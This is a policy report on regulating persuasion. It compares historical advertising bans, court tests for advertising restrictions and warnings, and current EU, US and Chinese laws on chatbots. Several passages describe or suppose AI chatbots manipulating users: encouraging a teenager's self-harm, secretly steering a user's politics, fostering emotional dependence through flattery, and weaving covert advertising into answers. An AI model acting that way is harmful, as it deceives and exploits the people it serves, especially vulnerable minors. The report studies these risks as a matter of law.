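The painkiller Vioxx was among the most heavily advertised drugs until its withdrawal in 2004, and researchers have linked it to thousands of heart attacks and sudden deaths. Companies often advertise new drugs before there is good evidence on long-term safety, and disclosure can't protect patients from a risk that nobody has yet established.

The US health department, HHS, cites research in which doctors were 17 times more likely to prescribe a drug when a patient asked for it. Patients who ask for a drug are also more likely to have the illness it treats, so advertising can't explain all of that difference. HHS also cites an official estimate that 10% more advertising goes with a 1% to 2.3% rise in drug spending, which is a better guide to the size of the effect.

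The main argument for allowing prescription drug advertisements is that they give people useful information. For example, someone with untreated symptoms may learn that a treatment exists. Zywicki (2026), in *FDA’s Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again*, defends them as information that patients can take to their doctors. Viewers also need a prescription to buy the drug, so a doctor considers the risks too. This safeguard is imperfect because doctors give in to patients. In a 2020 survey of 1,744 American adults, 23% said they would probably change doctors if they didn't get the brand they had asked for.

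It is hard to judge whether disclosure has failed, because for years the FDA barely enforced its rules. It sent more than 130 enforcement letters a year in the late 1990s and three in 2023. Between September 2025 and September 2026, it sent 296 letters about promotional material, according to *Pharma TV ad spend drops 4% in 2025 as digital gains 21%* (Rijo, 2026). In July 2026, Public Citizen petitioned for a full ban, arguing that tougher enforcement was too uncertain a remedy.

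The FDA now wants to bring back something like the rule from before 1997. *Coming Soon* (Levy and Wasserstein, 2026), by two lawyers who write about the agency, reports that the FDA planned to publish the proposal in December 2026. If it goes ahead, broadcast advertisements would have to include the full risk summary. Levy and Wasserstein expect this to make the advertisements too long to afford, which would in effect ban them, and experts quoted in *Experts* (Eglovitch, 2026) agree. The FDA acknowledges that the rule could lead companies to reduce or stop advertising.

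The longer list looks worse than the present one as disclosure. The FDA used to advise companies to concentrate on the most important risks because consumers understand an exhaustive list less well. If the longer list acted as a ban, the ban would be partial. By one industry count, drug companies spent $18.7 billion on digital advertising in 2025 and $6.9 billion on television, and the digital share was already growing. The FDA has separately promised to watch social media and chatbots more closely.

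### The conditions compared

The table sets the three bans beside American drug advertising.

| Condition | Cigarettes on air (US, 1971) | Subliminal advertising (US) | Advertising to children (Quebec, Sweden) | Drug advertising (allowed in US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or irreversible harm | Yes | None shown | Mostly no | Sometimes |
| Addiction or another loss of control | Yes | Feared, never shown | No | For a few drugs |
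| Audience cannot use the information | Partly: young children | Yes | Yes under 7–8; disputed above | Partly, but a doctor can |
| Concealment built into the technique | No | Yes | No | No |
| Harm to others | Not a ground in 1971 | No | Slight | Some: higher public spending |
| Milder measures tried and found wanting | Partly | No | Partly | Disputed |
| Little legitimate value lost | Yes, except the anti-smoking messages | Yes | Mostly | Disputed |
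| Enforceable definition | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |

Every ban met three conditions, at least in part: the audience couldn't use the information, the ban removed little of legitimate value, and the banned practice had an enforceable definition. A cigarette commercial on the radio is easy to identify. Advertising to children is harder to identify, because children also watch family programmes, but a toy commercial during a cartoon is a clear case. Workable definitions may recur partly because lawmakers are likely to drop a ban they can't put into words.

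The other five conditions don't recur. Concealment mattered only for subliminal advertising, and severe harm and addiction only for cigarettes. Harm to others played no real part. One of Wright's arguments against the cigarette ban was that smokers directly harmed only themselves, and the movement for non-smokers' rights grew later in the 1970s. Milder measures had not consistently failed before a ban, and broadcasters banned subliminal advertising without trying any first.

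When the harm is serious, governments seem more willing to ban a form of persuasion even if the other reasons for a ban are weak. Adult smokers could read the label on the pack, so the argument that the audience couldn't use the information was much weaker for cigarettes than for toys, but cigarettes were addictive and killed people. Severe harm was not enough to get drug advertising banned in the United States, since drugs also cure people and the information in the ads may have some value. Countries that ban drug advertising have the same evidence about the drugs, so they presumably value the information less or trust disclosure less.

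Whether companies oppose a ban also matters, at least in the United States. The tobacco industry proposed ending its own broadcast advertising, and broadcasters gave up subliminal messages before any regulator ordered them to. These steps cost them little or even benefited them. Advertisers and television companies had much more to lose from a ban on children's advertising. They fought it, and the FTC's proposal failed despite the developmental research behind it.

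## What do courts require before they accept a ban?

Courts seldom ask a government to prove exactly how much a ban will achieve. They usually accept that advertising works and focus on whether a milder rule would have been enough. Most of the bans that courts rejected failed on that point. American judges are stricter than most, even about disclosure. Congress ordered graphic warnings on cigarette packs in 2009, and none has appeared on American packs since.

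### The American test for advertising

In 1942 the US Supreme Court held unanimously that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, did not cover advertising (Constitutional Accountability Center, 2012). The Court later gave advertising partial protection. The 1971 ban on cigarette commercials came before that change, so its survival is a weak guide to how judges would treat a similar ban now.

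The present test comes from a case about electricity. During the fuel shortage of 1973, New York ordered utilities to stop promoting the use of electricity, and it kept the ban after the shortage eased. Powell (1980), in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission*, set out four questions for the Court's majority:

1. Does the advertisement concern something lawful, without misleading people? If not, the government may ban it.
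2. Does the government have a substantial interest in restricting it?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
4. Does the restriction go no further than necessary?

New York didn't claim that the utility's advertising was misleading or concerned anything unlawful, so the First Amendment protected it. The ban passed the second and third questions because the state had a substantial interest in saving energy and the ban directly advanced it. The Court needed no statistics on the third, because the utility was unlikely to have fought the ban unless it thought that promotion sold electricity. But the ban also covered advertisements for efficient appliances, and the state hadn't shown that a narrower rule would fail. Powell suggested requiring the utility to state how efficient and expensive its service was, and this untried disclosure rule helped to defeat the ban.

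The Court also decided *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2001) on the fourth question. Massachusetts had banned outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. Federal law prevented states from regulating cigarette advertising, so the free-speech ruling concerned cigars and smokeless tobacco, according to the Tobacco Control Laws website. The justices accepted that seeing less advertising would reduce underage use. They objected that adults may buy tobacco and companies may tell them about it, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported.

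A circle with a radius of 1,000 feet covers about 72 acres, or a ninth of a square mile. In a city with a school or playground every few blocks, a rule written to protect children would leave few places to advertise to adults. The Court did uphold limits on where shops could place the products themselves.

Justice Clarence Thomas wanted to protect advertising as fully as other speech. He warned that the arguments for restricting tobacco advertising would apply equally to food and alcohol, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly*. Britain has since restricted food advertising, so his worry was realistic.

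### Making companies state facts

American courts are more lenient when a law makes an advertiser add a fact. The test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about an Ohio lawyer named Zauderer, who advertised that he would work for a share of any winnings but didn't mention that clients who lost would still owe court costs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Assessing Commercial Disclosure*, a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what the advertiser is selling if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. Ohio didn't have to survey clients to show that the advertisements misled them, because the Court thought the risk of deception was obvious.

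A disclosure requirement can still fail this test. In 2018 the Supreme Court rejected a California law that made unlicensed pregnancy centres say in all their advertising that they had no medical licence. California hadn't shown that anyone was confused, and the requirement applied to advertisements of any length. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages.

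A short statement that a chatbot is an AI looks fairly safe under this test. A company could more easily challenge a statement that its chatbot "may manipulate you" by arguing that this is the government's opinion.

### The graphic warnings in court

In 2009 Congress wrote nine new cigarette warnings and told the FDA to add colour pictures. The FDA chose nine pictures in 2011 and put the quitline number, 1-800-QUIT-NOW, beside each one. Five tobacco companies sued. They accepted that Congress could require warnings and objected only to the pictures and the phone number.

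Tobacco companies won by two votes to one in the D.C. Circuit's *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2012). Judge Janice Rogers Brown held that the lenient test for required disclosures applied only to rules against deception, and that the warning pictures, such as one of a crying woman, weren't purely factual and tried to "browbeat consumers into quitting". The court therefore used the *Central Hudson* test and asked whether the pictures would reduce smoking, which was the FDA's stated aim.

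Brown found not "a shred of evidence" that the pictures would reduce smoking. The FDA had tested them on 18,000 people online, but each person saw them only once. It also cited foreign studies in which warnings made smokers think about quitting, but Brown answered that this didn't show that they quit. The FDA's own analysis had predicted a fall of only 0.088 percentage points in the smoking rate, which the agency couldn't distinguish from zero. The four-week American trial in which pictures increased quitting came out four years later, and even that might not have satisfied Brown, who wanted evidence about smoking rates.

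The government did not appeal to the Supreme Court. In 2014 the full D.C. Circuit decided that the lenient test could also cover disclosures with aims other than preventing deception. In a new rule in 2020, the FDA disclaimed any aim of reducing smoking and sought only to improve public understanding. It also replaced seven of Congress's nine statements, adding less familiar harms such as bladder cancer, for a total of eleven warnings.

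The new aim worked as a defence of the pictures. In March 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that they were factual despite being upsetting and that they passed the lenient test. The Supreme Court refused to hear the companies' appeal that November, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration*.

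Two judges then blocked the rule for reasons unrelated to free speech. In January 2025 a Texas judge postponed it for the whole industry because the FDA had probably exceeded its powers by adding warnings and rewriting others. In August 2025 a Georgia judge cancelled the rule because the FDA had not published the raw data from its studies, but thought the FDA did have the power to change the number of warnings.

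Willett (2026), in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration*, upheld the Texas postponement for the Fifth Circuit on 18 August 2026, reasoning that the FDA can't require eleven warnings when Congress listed nine. He also saw little harm in delaying the rule, since it sought only to inform people and not to change what they did. An appeal in the Georgia case was still pending that day, and American packs have carried the same text warnings since 1984.

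### Canada

Tobacco companies have sued over stronger warnings in many countries and have mostly lost, health communication researcher Lucy Popova told Popular Science in *The contentious history of cigarette warning labels*. Canada is a useful comparison because its Supreme Court has both struck down and upheld advertising bans under the same test.

The Canadian Charter of Rights allows the government to limit a right if it can justify the limit. The government must show that its aim is pressing, that the limit is rationally connected to that aim and impairs the right as little as reasonably possible, and that the benefits are in proportion to the harm.

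In *Irwin Toy v. Quebec* (1989), a toy company challenged Quebec's ban on advertising to children under thirteen. The Court upheld it by three votes to two. Much of the evidence came from research that FTC staff had reviewed for their own abandoned ban. That evidence was clear for children up to about six and mixed for older ones. The majority held that the legislature needed only to judge reasonably where to draw the line, and that it could protect more than the most obviously vulnerable. Milder options existed, including industry self-regulation, but the majority thought they suited a less ambitious aim than Quebec's. The ban also still allowed advertisers to address parents.

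The judges did not ask whether Quebec's ban had changed what families bought, and the study that found a 13% fall in fast-food spending came out 22 years later. The dissenters thought the province hadn't even shown that children were at risk.

In *RJR-MacDonald v. Canada* (1995), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a near-total ban on tobacco advertising by five votes to four. Beverley McLachlin, one of the majority, accepted on grounds of logic and common sense that advertising helps to keep up demand. The ban failed because the government offered no evidence that a partial ban, such as one on advertisements that link smoking to an attractive way of life, would work less well. The government had studied alternatives to a total ban but refused to show the Court the documents. The majority also rejected mandatory unattributed health warnings because the government hadn't explained why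 warnings attributed to it would work less well.

Parliament passed a narrower law in 1997 that still banned lifestyle advertising, advertising that could appeal to young people, and sponsorship. But companies could give adults facts about their products and brands through addressed mail, in publications with at least 85% adult readers, and in places closed to minors. The Court unanimously upheld this law in *Canada v. JTI-Macdonald* (2007), along with the rule that warnings must cover half the pack. The possibility that bigger warnings might have more effect was enough to justify that rule, and Parliament didn't have to settle for a weaker alternative.

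The economic studies of partial bans are hard to apply to these rulings. They suggest that banning advertising in only some channels has little effect in rich countries, which is the kind of evidence the government lacked in 1995. But the studies classify bans by how many channels they cover, such as television and print, while McLachlin was considering a ban on certain kinds of message in every channel.

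### Plain packaging in London and Geneva

Tobacco companies challenged Britain's plain packaging rules in the High Court, and Mr Justice Green rejected every argument on 19 May 2016, the day before the rules took effect. In *R (British American Tobacco) v. Secretary of State for Health*, he asked whether the rules were suitable for protecting health, whether a less restrictive measure would do equally well, and whether they struck a fair balance. A government review had predicted a "modest but important" reduction in smoking, and Green didn't require the government to give a precise figure.

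He was much harder on the companies' experts. Much of their work had not gone through peer review, and they largely ignored the industry's own internal documents about what packaging does. He also decided that the state owed the companies no compensation for the loss of their branding. The Court of Appeal agreed later that year.

Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia challenged Australia's plain packaging at the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO rules say a technical regulation may not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, and the complaining countries must prove that it does. The WTO panel ruled for Australia in June 2018, finding that plain packs could help reduce smoking and did so in practice. It relied partly on evidence about appeal and warnings, and partly on statistics that couldn't separate the effect of the packs from that of the larger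 picture warnings.

The complaining countries proposed higher taxes, a minimum buying age of 21, better anti-smoking campaigns and official approval of each pack design. The panel wasn't persuaded that any of these would reduce smoking as much while restricting trade less. This is difficult to achieve, because a measure that cuts smoking by the same amount will tend to cut tobacco imports by the same amount. When Honduras and the Dominican Republic appealed, the WTO's Appellate Body faulted part of the panel's reasoning about how much the alternatives would reduce smoking. It still upheld the result in June 2020, because the two countries hadn't shown that the alternatives would restrict trade less.

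### Who has to prove what

| Ruling | Measure | Proof of effect the judges wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Central Hudson* (US, 1980) | Ban on promoting electricity | Common sense | Struck down: too broad |
| *Lorillard* (US, 2001) | No outdoor tobacco advertising near schools | Studies of young people | Struck down: too broad |
| D.C. Circuit (US, 2012) | Graphic warnings | A material fall in smoking | Struck down: no proof |
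| Fifth Circuit (US, 2024) | Graphic warnings | None on smoking | Upheld, then blocked on other grounds |
| *Irwin Toy* (Canada, 1989) | Ban on advertising to children | None on purchases | Upheld |
| *RJR-MacDonald* (Canada, 1995) | Near-total tobacco advertising ban | Common sense | Struck down: milder ban not ruled out |
| *JTI-Macdonald* (Canada, 2007) | Narrower tobacco advertising ban | Reasonable expectation | Upheld |
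| High Court (England, 2016) | Plain packaging | Reasonable expectation | Upheld |
| WTO (2018 and 2020) | Plain packaging | Some contribution, large or small | Upheld |

The evidence was uncertain in nearly all of these cases, so the result depended heavily on which side had the burden of proof. The D.C. Circuit put the burden on the government and asked for evidence on smoking rates, where the data are worst. At the WTO, the burden fell on the complaining countries. Chipty's estimate for Australia was useful evidence at the WTO but might well have failed before the D.C. Circuit.

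A government can also lower the burden by choosing a more modest aim, as the FDA did. This seems a poor incentive, because the FDA wanted the pictures in order to reduce smoking but had a better chance of defending them once it dropped that aim.

### Why politics gets more protection

Powell gave two reasons for letting states regulate what advertisements say. A company knows its own product well enough to check its claims, and the profit motive will keep it advertising even under strict rules. Neither reason applies to political speech. No official can certify whether immigration is too high, and a citizen with nothing to sell may keep quiet if speaking carries the risk of a fine. Officials enforcing rules on political speech might also be biased by their interest in staying in office.

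On the day it decided *Central Hudson*, the Court also held that utilities have full protection when they comment on public issues. A law that restricts political speech because of its content must usually survive strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. By one count that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the Supreme Court had upheld only two speech restrictions under this standard by 2018. Falsehood alone doesn't remove protection. A state may ban a misleading advertisement, but in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Court struck down a law against lying about military medals.

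Other democracies balance this differently. Britain bans paid political advertising on television and radio, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in 2013 by nine votes to eight. The majority accepted that the ban stopped wealthy groups from buying influence in a powerful medium while leaving newspapers, the internet and broadcast debates open to them.

### Chatbots and deepfakes

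American judges have only begun to decide whether the First Amendment covers what a chatbot writes. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of a companion app, after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with one of its chatbots for months, killed himself. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case continue. She wrote that the company hadn't explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", and that she wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that they were. She did accept that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the question.

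Users' right to hear may matter more than whether a chatbot counts as a speaker. Powell based protection for advertising on its value to the people who hear it. On that reasoning, a voter's interest in hearing an argument is the same whether a person or a program composed it. A campaign that writes a chatbot's instructions is also clearly trying to say something. The case for protection is weaker when nobody chose the message, as with a companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging self-harm.

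Laws on political deepfakes have done badly in court. California passed two in 2024, after Christopher Kohls posted a parody in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her a "diversity hire". One law let people sue over deceptive AI content about candidates around elections, and the other made large platforms remove or label it. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez suspended most of the first law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He thought people could answer a misleading video with their own speech, and that existing laws against defamation and fraud already covered the worst cases. In August 2025 he struck down both laws, ruling that the first violated the First Amendment and that the second conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

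The first law allowed parody if it carried a label, but the label's text had to be as large as the largest other text in the video. In Kohls's case, the label would have filled the screen. In the 2024 ruling, Mendez left in force one part of the law, which required a spoken disclosure in audio-only content.

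## What do current laws on persuasive AI disclose, restrict or forbid?

The first American chatbot laws required identity notices, the form of disclosure that helped users least in the experiments. New York and California have since decided to restrict what chatbots may do with minors, and the European Commission has proposed similar restrictions. For adults, American laws still require little more than notices. The EU already forbids AI systems that manipulate people of any age, but only if the manipulation causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

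| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it does for adults | What it does for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies since August 2026 | Identity notices, AI-content labels | Same |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Applies since February 2025 | Prohibits harmful manipulation and exploitation | Same, and youth counts as a vulnerability |
| EU Regulation 2024/900 | Applies since October 2025 | Political advertisers must name sponsors and disclose targeting | Also bans targeting people well below voting age |
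| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed November 2026 | Prohibits manipulative interfaces | Also bans advertising based on profiling |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed September 2026 | Nothing, after an age check | Restricts chatbot design |
| New York, 2025 law | In force | Reminders, suicide protocol | Same |
| New York, Senate Bill 9051B | From January 2027 | Nothing | Prohibits 12 categories of feature |
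| California, SB 243 | In force | Identity notices, suicide protocol | Break reminders, limits on sexual content |
| California, SB 1119 | Most duties from July 2027 | Nothing, after an age check | Restricts design, requires audits |
| China's labelling measures | In force since September 2025 | AI-content labels | Same |

### The EU's notices and labels

Under Article 50, a company that provides a chatbot must design it so that users learn they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction. The company can skip the notice if this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This exception is sensible because the notice matters most for a bot that could pass for a person. New York also requires reminders during long conversations, which Article 50 does not.

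A company whose system generates text, images, sound or video must put a mark on the output that software can detect. A 2026 amendment gave companies with generators already on the market a few extra months to comply. An organisation that publishes a deepfake must tell viewers that it is one. If the work is evidently satirical or artistic, the disclosure can be made in a way that doesn't spoil it, so a parody like Christopher Kohls's would not need a label that fills the screen.

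AI-written text must carry a visible label only if it informs the public on matters of public interest. Even then, it needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A campaign could therefore leave the label off its AI-written leaflets by having a staff member check them and taking editorial responsibility for them. This exemption removes little protection, because labels hardly change how persuasive a written argument is.

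Since October 2025, EU Regulation 2024/900 has required political advertisements to state that they are political, who sponsored them, which election or law they concern, and whether they were targeted at particular people. Advertisers may use personal data to target these advertisements online only with the person's explicit consent, and may not profile people by sensitive traits such as religion or health. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU rather than comply, objecting to the burden and the legal uncertainty.

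A chatbot that a party funds to promote its candidate seems to fit the regulation's broad definition of political advertising, although the drafters clearly had posters and online advertisements in mind. Disclosing only the sponsor's name may not reduce the chatbot's effect much. The notice that halved the effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment also revealed the chatbot's instructions, and the regulation doesn't require sponsors to disclose those.

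### What the EU forbids

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act concerns techniques of persuasion. A company breaks it only if all of these are true:

1. Its AI system uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive".
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
3. Someone therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
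4. The decision causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) forbids AI systems that exploit someone's vulnerability due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" if this materially distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the company deceived no one. Fines for violating Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €15 million or 3% for violating Article 50.

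The harm threshold makes the prohibition narrow. Unlike the American policy on subliminal advertising, the prohibition allows hidden techniques unless they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 count physical, psychological and financial harm, and treat persuasion as lawful if it is open about its aims and leaves people free to decide. An assistant that secretly argues against its user's politics for eight weeks is deceptive, but it would be hard to show that a one-point shift in the user's views caused significant harm.

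The preamble to the AI Act recognises that harm can build up over time, which fits emotional dependence on companion apps, but Article 5(1)(b) doesn't list loneliness as a vulnerability. A lonely adult would have to qualify through age, disability or social situation instead. Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the drafters did not have relationships with chatbots in mind.

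### What the Commission wants to add

The Commission has made two proposals that would fill some of these gaps, but the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on them before they become law.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would cover every company that sells to consumers. Article 10 would forbid them to run online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", as quoted in the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Unlike Article 5 of the AI Act, Article 10 has no threshold of significant harm. The EU already has a similarly worded rule for online platforms, but that rule excludes practices that consumer law covers. The proposal would also recognise that any "misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement can make them vulnerable. That could include a recent bereavement, which Article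 5(1)(b) of the AI Act does not mention.

It is less clear how far Article 10 would control what a chatbot writes. The proposal's blacklist deals with tricks in the layout of a website or app, such as making it much harder to cancel a subscription than to start one. The chatbots in the e-book experiment steered people by how they described the books, and a court would have to decide whether those descriptions are part of the interface. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, which relies on press reports of a leaked draft, describes specific provisions for chatbots that simulate personal relationships and for AI shopping agents. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), by Sibony, Esposito and two other consumer-law scholars, lists AI agents among the subjects on which the proposal still needs scrutiny.

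The proposed Digital Fairness Act would protect minors more than adults. A company could not use profiling to target advertising at someone it knew "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor, but it would not have to find out whether they were one. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026), all users could switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling, and games could not sell minors loot boxes, whose contents are unknown until after purchase. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposal leaves it out.

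Article 14 of the EU KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September, would require companies to avoid chatbot features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". It covers both general and companion chatbots if minors can use them. By default, a chatbot could not use what a minor had told it in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. Companies would have to assess risks before launch, and all but the smallest would have to keep monitoring them afterwards.

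Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026) reported that chatbots would be disabled by default for minors. Roeingh describes a narrower rule, under which social networks, video services and games could not switch on a built-in chatbot automatically or display it prominently to minors, though a teenager could still look for one. A European Parliament committee had wanted to go further in 2025, calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents agreed, according to the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. That would have restricted the audience, whereas the Commission chose to restrict design and proposed age limits only for social media and video-sharing accounts.

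Roeingh gives the example of a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, so a regulator would have to judge the pattern over weeks. The rule on memory is easier to check, because software either uses old conversations or doesn't. But memory can also protect a child, since a chatbot that forgets last night's talk of suicide could miss a warning sign today. The safety exception covers that case, though it means the company has to keep the record.

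### New York and California

New York's 2025 law on AI companions covers users of all ages. It requires companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours in a long one. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. The law does not otherwise restrict the content of conversations.

Senate Bill 9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, goes much further for under-18s. It prohibits 12 categories of "unsafe AI companion features" from 1 January 2027. A chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is a real person, or that it has emotions, opinions or a real relationship with them, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). It may not use flattery, encourage secrecy or unhealthy behaviour, or send sexually explicit messages.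 It also may not build emotional dependency, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Companies face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order them to shut the chatbot down.

Under New York's law, companies may still offer a companion to a 15-year-old, but it can't claim feelings or a relationship, so it loses most of what makes it a companion. The ban on flattery covers the kind of influence that warnings failed to reduce in the experiments. It is also the hardest part to define, because telling a child that her story is good could be flattery or ordinary encouragement. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, thinks the categories are broadly worded and that it's unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Officials could mostly enforce the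 definitions in all the historical bans on persuasion compared earlier, but they may not be able to enforce parts of this law.

In 2025, California's legislature passed both a disclosure law for companion chatbots and a ban on offering some of them to children. SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires notices that the chatbot is an AI and a suicide-prevention protocol, and makes companies remind users they know to be minors to take a break every three hours. *AB 1064* (California Legislature, 2025) would have prohibited offering a companion chatbot to children if it could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence or have sexually explicit conversations with them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, warning that it could amount to a total ban on minors using such products. His concern was reasonable, because a language model can foreseeably produce almost any text, so few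 companies could have been sure of meeting the bill's test.

Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, along with limits on addictive social media features for under-16s. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had written the vetoed bill, was one of its three authors, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. The new law mostly regulates how companies manage risk. From July 2027, a company that lets children use its chatbot must assess the dangers before release, publish a child safety policy, submit to independent audits and switch off long-term memory by default, as the lawyers Eichen and Leong explain in *Adam's Law* (2026). Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the package also limits chatbot sessions.

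SB 1119 also repeals the three protections that SB 243 gave only to minors, including the notice that they are talking to an AI and the break reminders. Less than a year after the reminders took effect, California's lawmakers evidently decided that they were not enough for children. No trial had shown that, so the change was based more on lawsuits, parents' testimony and reasoning about how children use chatbots than on evidence that the notices had failed.

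An older California law deals with persuasion directly. Since 2019, it has been illegal to use an online bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of its messages and so sell them something or influence their vote. A bot's owner avoids liability by disclosing that it is a bot, so this law also relies on an identity notice.

### Which chatbots count

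A rule that covers only apps sold as companions is easy to avoid, because people confide in general assistants too. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that it makes no sense for policy to separate AI companions from other chatbots that people use for companionship, since the risks come from the same technology and design.

California's definition partly does this. It covers any system that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations, whatever its maker intended. Eichen and Leong expect it to include some general chatbots, though it excludes customer service bots and some video game characters. The EU KIDS Act explicitly includes general chatbots. The U.S. Senate bill *CHAT Act 2.0* (2026) instead covers systems whose "primary purpose" is simulating friendship, emotional interaction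 or therapy, or that exist mainly for education. A general assistant would seem to fall outside that wording even if thousands of teenagers used it as a friend.

The definitions are so broad that a homework assistant that remembers a pupil's weak points may count as a companion in California and have its memory turned off by default, even though nobody would call it manipulative.

### Bills in Congress and the fight over state laws

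Congress had passed no general law on persuasive chatbots when New York acted, although members had introduced several bills. Like the state laws, most of these concern children:

- The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), from John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would require safety by design, parental settings and independent audits, and would prohibit advertising targeted at children.
- The CHATBOT Act would let parents limit features that keep children talking, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026).
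- The U.S. House of Representatives' *Conversational AI Services Act* (2026) would forbid companies to mislead people into thinking that a chatbot provides professional psychological care that would require a licence.

The wording on psychological care covers adults as well as minors. It bans a specific deception that a company can easily avoid, so it would probably burden honest companies very little.

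S. 4199, a bill before the U.S. Congress, argues that advertising inside chatbots could be far more covert than ordinary digital advertising, because a company could weave it into answers or train the model to favour certain products. Its findings focus on minors, who often can't recognise such advertising. Adults in the e-book experiment were not much better at recognising it, even with "Sponsored" labels, so the case for protecting minors also applies to adults.

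States have moved much faster. Twelve had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills and fears a patchwork that is expensive to comply with and protects few children. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and narrow safeguards to age verification and blanket bans. The worry about cost is reasonable, since a company that operates in both New York and California will soon have to satisfy both a list of forbidden features and a system of audits. The case for transparency is weaker, at least if it means notices, because nobody has shown that notices reduce emotional dependence.

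In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, including any that force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. The order also called for a proposed federal law that would override state AI rules but preserve their child safety protections. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. But the order gives states another reason to write rules for children. If Congress passed the kind of law the order calls for, New York would probably keep its restrictions for minors but might lose its reminders for adults.

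### China

China requires more labelling than the EU. Under measures in force since 1 September 2025, services that generate text, images, sound or video must put visible or audible labels on content that could mislead the public, and record its origin in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for that metadata and warn users when content is, or appears to be, AI-generated. Platforms therefore do some of the labelling that the EU leaves to publishers, though the metadata is no harder to remove in China than elsewhere.

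In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personality and form emotional bonds with users. The draft combined disclosure with bans. It required an identity notice and a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, and it banned emotional manipulation and designing a service to make users dependent. The bans covered adults as well as children, and children would also need a guardian's consent to use emotional companions. Unlike Article 5 of the AI Act, the ban on designing for dependence did not require proof of significant harm. The draft also forbade content that endangers national security or spreads rumours, a reminder that a government can use rules on manipulation to control speech it dislikes.

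### Adults, minors and age checks

New York and California both began by requiring notices and later restricted chatbots only for minors. The EU took the opposite order. Its ban on harmful manipulation, which also protects adults, began to apply 18 months before its identity notice requirements. The laws also treat commercial persuasion more strictly than political persuasion. The EU's rules on political advertising require sponsors to identify themselves and limit how they target audiences, but they do not limit how persuasive a chatbot may be. None of the laws in force described here requires a company to disclose what it instructs a chatbot to make people believe, although disclosure of intent has the best experimental support of any notice for political persuasion.

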